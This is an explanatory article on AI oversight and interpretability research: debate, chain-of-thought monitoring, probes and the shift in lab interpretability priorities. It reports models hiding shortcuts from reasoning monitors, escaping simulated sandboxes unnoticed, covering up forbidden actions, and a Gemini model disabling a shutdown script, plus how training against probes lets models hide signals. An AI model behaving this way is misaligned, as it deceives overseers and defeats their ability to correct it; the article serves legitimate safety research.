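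Falsehoods were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The truth also had a smaller advantage when a language model did the persuading than when a human did, and that advantage may shrink further as models get more persuasive. This fits Khan and colleagues' results for consultancy. A separate question is whether an opponent would restore the advantage with today's models. This matters because debate depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth.

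### A much stronger opponent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025) tried to estimate how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which one side attempts something that the other tries to stop. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. At a gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven.

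The researchers fitted lines relating general ability to skill at each game, then used them to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time give 0.9³, or about 73%. The table gives the estimated success rates for a 400-point gap, with the best number of steps for each game.

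| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's score is far higher than those of the other three games, but a judge would get 50% by guessing at random. So the overseer would not be much use in any of the four games against a model this much stronger.

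Some of these projections are shaky. In the backdoor games actually played, even the strongest attackers did not succeed much more than half the time against the weakest overseers, which is hard to reconcile with a projected overseer win rate of only 10%. More capable attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The attackers were also prompted to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might be better or worse at it. More encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that on most of the debate datasets, judges improved with general ability while debaters stayed about equally hard to judge, so it may help to use the most capable trusted model as the judge.

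### Reading the reasoning

A judge can also read the model's chain of thought, where a cheating model sometimes writes that it is cheating. The judge can be much weaker than the model, because noticing a stated plan to cheat takes less skill than finding the trick in the code. For example, GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini by reading its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that reading the reasoning catches more misbehaviour than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

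Reading a model's chain of thought is probably the most useful oversight method that developers have today, though they did very little to make it possible. Models reason in readable language because they learned from human text and do better on hard problems when they write out the steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity".

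Training against a model's written reasoning can remove the opportunity to monitor it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

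If the 26% rise meant 26% more shortcuts, a model that started with 100 would have ended with 126, and the number it did not admit in its reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have detected 80 shortcuts, down from 89, and a developer might well have concluded that the penalty was working.

The run was small and not part of any released model. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, according to the passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). So the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

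### Less to read

A model's written reasoning may become less informative over time even if developers never penalise it. A model is harder to monitor if it can solve problems without writing any reasoning, or can control what its written reasoning contains when asked to. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied both abilities at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*

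The first ability improved as base models got better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. Having either ability doesn't show that a model hides anything, and Wang, Low and colleagues call both imperfect proxies. But developers can't easily give up the better text prediction that drives the first ability, because it is a central aim of pretraining.

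OpenAI was more optimistic about control in an earlier study, which found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and that further training after pretraining made them worse at it. The later result on reinforcement learning suggests the opposite, so the effect may depend on the kind of training. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any current model, which nobody noticed at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

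The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured similar abilities in its own tests. Its May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews and described how oversight might erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

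凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

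A third experiment tested a monitor that saw a model's actions but not its reasoning. Researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, restricted environments meant to contain them. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version had its safeguards off but still refused to try in 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

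AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's reasoning also revealed less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The commentary argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan because it was not using other white-box methods, though it was investing more in alternatives.

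### What activations could add

As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, activations may become the only direct record of it. A judge with access to them might learn that a debater's internal state resembles that of a model producing a statement it computes to be false, or that a programmer model detected a shortcut it left out of its output. Access to evidence missing from the text is the best argument for combining interpretability with oversight.

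How much a judge would gain depends on which cases the internal evidence gets right. In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% accurate on those. With an overall accuracy of 88%, they must have been right on about

(0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) ÷ 0.35 ≈ 77%

of the remaining questions. Suppose a probe gave a simple verdict on which debater was lying, and the judge followed it whenever unsure. The probe would have to be right more than 77% of the time on those questions to help at all. At 90%, it would raise overall accuracy by four or five points. A probe that did very well on easy questions and no better than 77% on hard ones would add nothing.

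Neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues gave judges access to the debaters' activations, so neither study tested whether that access helps. The nearest evidence is Karvonen and colleagues' finding that tools for interpreting activations didn't help strong language models predict another model's behaviour. That is a reason not to expect much from current tools, but those predictors had an informative conversation to read and weren't trying to catch a lie. A judge with a 40-minute problem and no written working would have far less information.

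A direct test would use Kenton and colleagues' tasks without hidden text, where debate helped least. Some judges would get readings from the debaters' activations, and others would get an extra round of debate or a critic that used the same amount of compute. If developers then trained the debaters on verdicts that depended on a probe, the debaters might learn to score as honest on the probe, as Google's model learned not to mention its shortcuts. It would be safer to keep the probe out of the reward and use it to decide which answers people should check more carefully.

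## Why two laboratories changed their interpretability research, and who disagrees

Many interpretability researchers originally wanted to reverse-engineer models, which means breaking a network into parts and explaining how the parts produce its behaviour. They hoped to do this thoroughly enough to say whether a model is safe, a much more ambitious aim than building a probe that helps a judge. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since made this aim a lower priority. Some researchers think the teams gave up too early, and others think the field should never have tried.

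### A brain scan by 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for the ambitious aim in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. He wanted a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, then scan it again. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

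Amodei argued that behavioural tests can't show whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model would try to behave well in them. He compared such tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He was optimistic because Anthropic had found over 30 million SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet and had begun to trace circuits, which are groups of features that work together. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas helps activate one for Austin.

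But Amodei also estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. He bet that researchers would be able to reliably scan very advanced models within five to ten years, but feared that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's target for 2027 was therefore an attempt to have reliable scans ready before such AI arrived, and he thought the attempt might fail.

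### Why a clean scan proves little

In May 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that interpretability would not reliably detect deception in superintelligent AI, though he had once believed it would. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard of reliability. His view doesn't directly contradict Amodei's target, since a tool could find most problems and still fall far short of 99.9%.

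One of Nanda's reasons is that explanations of models leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that after replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction of it, a model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. SAEs may have improved since, but the Claude NLAs also leave 20% to 40% of the variance in activations unexplained. These gaps would matter less if deception is in the part of a model that is easier to interpret, as Nanda guessed, though he admitted he couldn't be sure.

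Researchers also don't know how often their tools are wrong, because nobody knows the right answers for an ordinary model. Sharkey and colleagues add that current methods for breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. Researchers can plant faults in models to create known answers, but they have too few of these to establish that a tool rarely misses a fault. If a tool found the fault in all 56 of *AuditBench*'s models, its true miss rate could still be about 5%, by the rule of three. Supporting a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 successes in a row, on faults that resemble real ones.

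Nanda's strongest reason is that it is very hard to prove that something is absent. Say there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and a scan detects 80% of deceptive models without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance that the model is deceptive is

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

The scan has removed most of the risk, which is well worth doing. But to get the risk below 0.1%, it would have to detect more than 99% of deceptive models, and developers would have to know that it did.

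Nanda thinks black-box methods have equally deep problems, so he recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. He made an exception for a future in which AI systems do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research, because he didn't feel able to predict the result. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summed up his position as a warning that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective.

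### DeepMind's turn to measurable tasks

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from reverse-engineering. According to Google DeepMind's summary, the team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, long chains of thought and complicated environments. Meanwhile, more capable models had made it possible to study safety problems that used to be hypothetical.

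The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that should track progress towards it. It tries simple methods first, such as prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develops new ones only if those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should check whether they have found anything that helps with a real task.

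The team's main example is Anthropic's attempt to suppress test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the model's measured rate of misalignment from 0% to about 8%. Researchers subtracted a vector they had found simply by comparing the model's activations on prompts describing a test with its activations on prompts describing a real user. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reasonably concluded that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this success.

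In another case, the team could explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would shut down before it could finish them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers specified that shutdown took absolute precedence over the maths, the model always complied.

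Nanda and colleagues have kept some long-term work. They still value SAEs for suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, even though SAEs performed worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests. They accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and say some of the field should pursue it, though their own team disagrees about how much. They argue only that the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a more practical one, because curiosity already draws plenty of people to undirected research.

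### Anthropic's turn to monitoring and investigations

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey emphasises new needs rather than the disappointing results that DeepMind emphasised. Reading a model's text may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to know what they were "thinking" at the time. The team therefore works on detecting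 misalignment that models don't express and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

The team still does basic science on how models think and generalise, partly to predict how training will affect alignment, and it still develops tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into words. The original averages its calculations over many tokens, some of which add a lot of noise. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate translation for each group and mostly discards the groups that translate badly. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate concepts a model used, such as "Texas" in the question about Dallas, more reliably than the original.

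Even if the need for such tools is greater, Anthropic does not yet treat white-box monitoring as reliable enough to be a main defence. When it investigated the cybersecurity incidents, it learned much more from editing and rerunning transcripts than from reading activations, and its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. Anthropic therefore looks unlikely to reach Amodei's target unless progress in 2027 is much faster.

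The two teams also work differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. His group tends to try many tools on an odd behaviour until someone understands it. DeepMind's team thinks the group is unusually good at this and doubts that most researchers could relax the two-week rule as successfully.

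### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim within days of DeepMind's announcement. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and the programmer can easily form a wrong picture. A proper debugger shows everything at once and reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making.

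He also argues that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working on future models. If they understand the mechanism, they have a better chance of noticing that a new kind of model breaks it.

Gao also disputes the idea that researchers can't measure progress in ambitious work. They can test a proposed circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values and checking whether the model still performs the task. In 2022, a well-known study explained one simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues have since explained tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

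This is a large improvement, but it comes from small models trained from scratch to have few connections, so developers can't use the method directly to audit an existing model. Gao hopes the method could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and that this would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He acknowledges that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests available.

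One commenter on Gao's post argued that people can't fully understand a model because it absorbs more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. If researchers settle for answers that are only more robust, the commenter argued, the ambitious aim is hard to distinguish from the practical one. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue, since it may hold up better for very different AI systems.

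### Whether single neurons make sense

Amodei's essay gave the usual view that most neurons, the basic units in a language model's layers, respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Researchers explain this by superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. SAEs were an attempt to separate these concepts.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in a post that researchers had misread much of this apparent mess. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he went back to Inception v1, an early image-recognition network with a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. He found that the neuron detects a V shape that cars and cats share, although it seems to mix unrelated concepts.

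Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

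*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested a related idea on open language models. A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the model's running total, so Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training an SAE or a probe. The chosen neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted through fine-tuning.

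These results make the usual view of neurons look too pessimistic. But knowing what every neuron does would not explain how the neurons work together. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and a behaviour such as deception might depend on many neurons that each look harmless on their own. Cammarata's claim could therefore be largely correct without bringing a reliable scan much closer.

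### What task scores might discourage

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises DeepMind's approach for a different reason. It argues that proxy tasks compare interpretability with black-box methods that avoid the extra work interpretability requires. The projects that survive are therefore the ones that beat those methods, whether or not they taught anyone how models work. The post recommends committing to either understanding or performance, and argues that NLAs fail at both.

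DeepMind's team had anticipated part of this objection. A proxy task can test understanding, for instance by asking researchers to discover a hidden goal or predict which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools help predict the effects of edits, which is close to the second example. The tools failed, and this is also evidence against them as sources of understanding. Nanda and colleagues also warn against trusting a proxy task too much. A lie detector could get a perfect score by recognising explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" and still miss real strategic deception.

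The criticism is more convincing for ideas that need years to mature. A two-week check would probably end many projects that look useless at first, including some that would later succeed. But waiting too long to test an idea can also waste time. Nanda's team spent the first half of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, and Nanda says he learned little until the team began testing what SAEs were good for.

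### Doubts about the whole field

Some critics object to much more than the ambitious programme. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 forum post, questioned whether the field's attractive pictures were reliable or useful, and said its writer had never seen anyone in industry use one popular method for explaining image classifiers. A participant in the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* replied that the post was too quick to extend its pessimism about reverse-engineering to less ambitious kinds of interpretability. The participant wanted research to have measurable results on some task or a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful.

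Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had produced little after years of effort because it rests on a mistaken assumption. They thought large AI models may be too complex to reduce to mechanisms that people can grasp. They preferred to work from the top down, starting with how a model as a whole represents a concept. In a comment on DeepMind's announcement, Hendrycks called the change "entirely foreseeable".

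Google and Anthropic both use probes to filter requests, which is now the best evidence that interpretability is used in practice. This does little to answer Hendrycks and Hiscott, however, because a probe can detect a harmful request without anyone understanding the underlying mechanism.

Another worry is that interpretability could speed up the development of more powerful AI. Researchers who learn how a model solves problems might find ways to make it solve them better. Even if they don't, explanations could make AI acceptable in more places. Amodei points out that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes uses, such as mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to explain. He also writes that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, and urges competitors to invest in it if they don't want that to happen. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability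 Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

None of this shows that interpretability has made models more capable. But assurance requires knowing about nearly everything in a network, while improving a model's capabilities might take only one good idea, so partial understanding could help capabilities before it helps assurance. This is a reason to doubt the objection that tools too weak to audit a model are probably too weak to redesign it. Partial understanding could also help safety early, through better monitors, so whether it helps safety or capabilities more depends on which findings researchers pursue and publish.

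### Training on internal signals

Developers could also use a model's internals to decide what it learns. Google DeepMind finds this exciting because most of a model's safety properties come from training, and because the approach may prevent faults that better data can't easily fix, such as behaving well only during training.

In one method, preventative steering, developers add a vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and leave it out afterwards. Suppose some bad data would normally teach a model to shift its activations by 4 along a direction for malice. If the developers add that shift, the model can fit the data without learning it. Once they stop adding it, the malice should disappear. A related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes the unwanted direction from the activations during training, so the model can't learn a solution that relies on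 it.

A more direct approach is to penalise the model whenever a probe detects something bad:

total loss = task loss + λ × probe score

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. The toy probe from earlier adds the first and third numbers of an activation, so the forgery request, with activation (2, 3, 5), scores 7. Training might lower the score by making the model stop planning harm. It might also move the same information into the second number, giving something like (0, 9, 0), while later layers learn to read it from there. The score would then be zero even though the model was still planning harm, and developers could no longer use the probe to find the plan.

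When Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, the model similarly stopped mentioning many of its shortcuts but kept taking them. That case involved text, so it doesn't show how easily models would learn to hide information in their activations. Google DeepMind expects that enough training pressure would break all the indirect methods too. It is most hopeful about gently steering a model towards one of two solutions that are roughly equally easy to learn.

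Developers can reduce the optimization pressure against a probe by using it only to choose between finished models. Picking the best of 16 models reveals at most 4 bits of information about the probe, because 2⁴ = 16. Training against the probe, by contrast, adjusts every weight at every step to lower the probe's score. Developers could also train with one probe and keep another for testing, but if the two read similar directions, training with the first may make the other unreliable.

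A supporter of ambitious interpretability broadened this argument in a comment on Gao's post, saying that any method that finds a signal and optimises against it encourages models to hide that signal. Practical methods may therefore be useful only up to a point. The commenter added that a deeper understanding could let developers correct the underlying problem and might be harder to evade. This claim about deeper understanding is conjecture, since nobody understands a large model well enough to test it.

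### Evidence, deadlines and acceptable risk

Experiments could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could plant a fault in a set of models, train half of them against one probe, and see whether other probes and behavioural tests still detect the fault. They could also label a model's neurons and check whether the labels predict what the model does on new prompts. Cammarata and his colleagues plan to publish technical results on modern language models soon.

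Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the results, because they depend on how soon powerful AI will arrive. The supporter who commented on Gao's post counts a research programme as promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Nanda and colleagues concentrate on current models because they expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble them if powerful AI arrives soon. Someone who expects such systems in two years has little reason to wait for an interpretable GPT-1, unless AI systems can do most of the remaining research.

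People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Richard Ngo, in a comment on DeepMind's post, complained that much of the AI safety field no longer tries to solve misalignment and settles for small improvements. He thought that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries by asking what would be useful within ten years. He considered DeepMind's approach more principled than most of the work he was criticising, and it was not his main target. Others replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, which can greatly reduce risk without solving the whole problem.

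Two people could agree that a monitor catches 90% of a model's attempts at sabotage and still disagree about whether to release the model. If each successful attempt does limited damage and developers retrain the model whenever they catch it, the monitor is very valuable. But if the damage from one successful attempt would be irreversible and the model can keep trying after it is caught, it has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.
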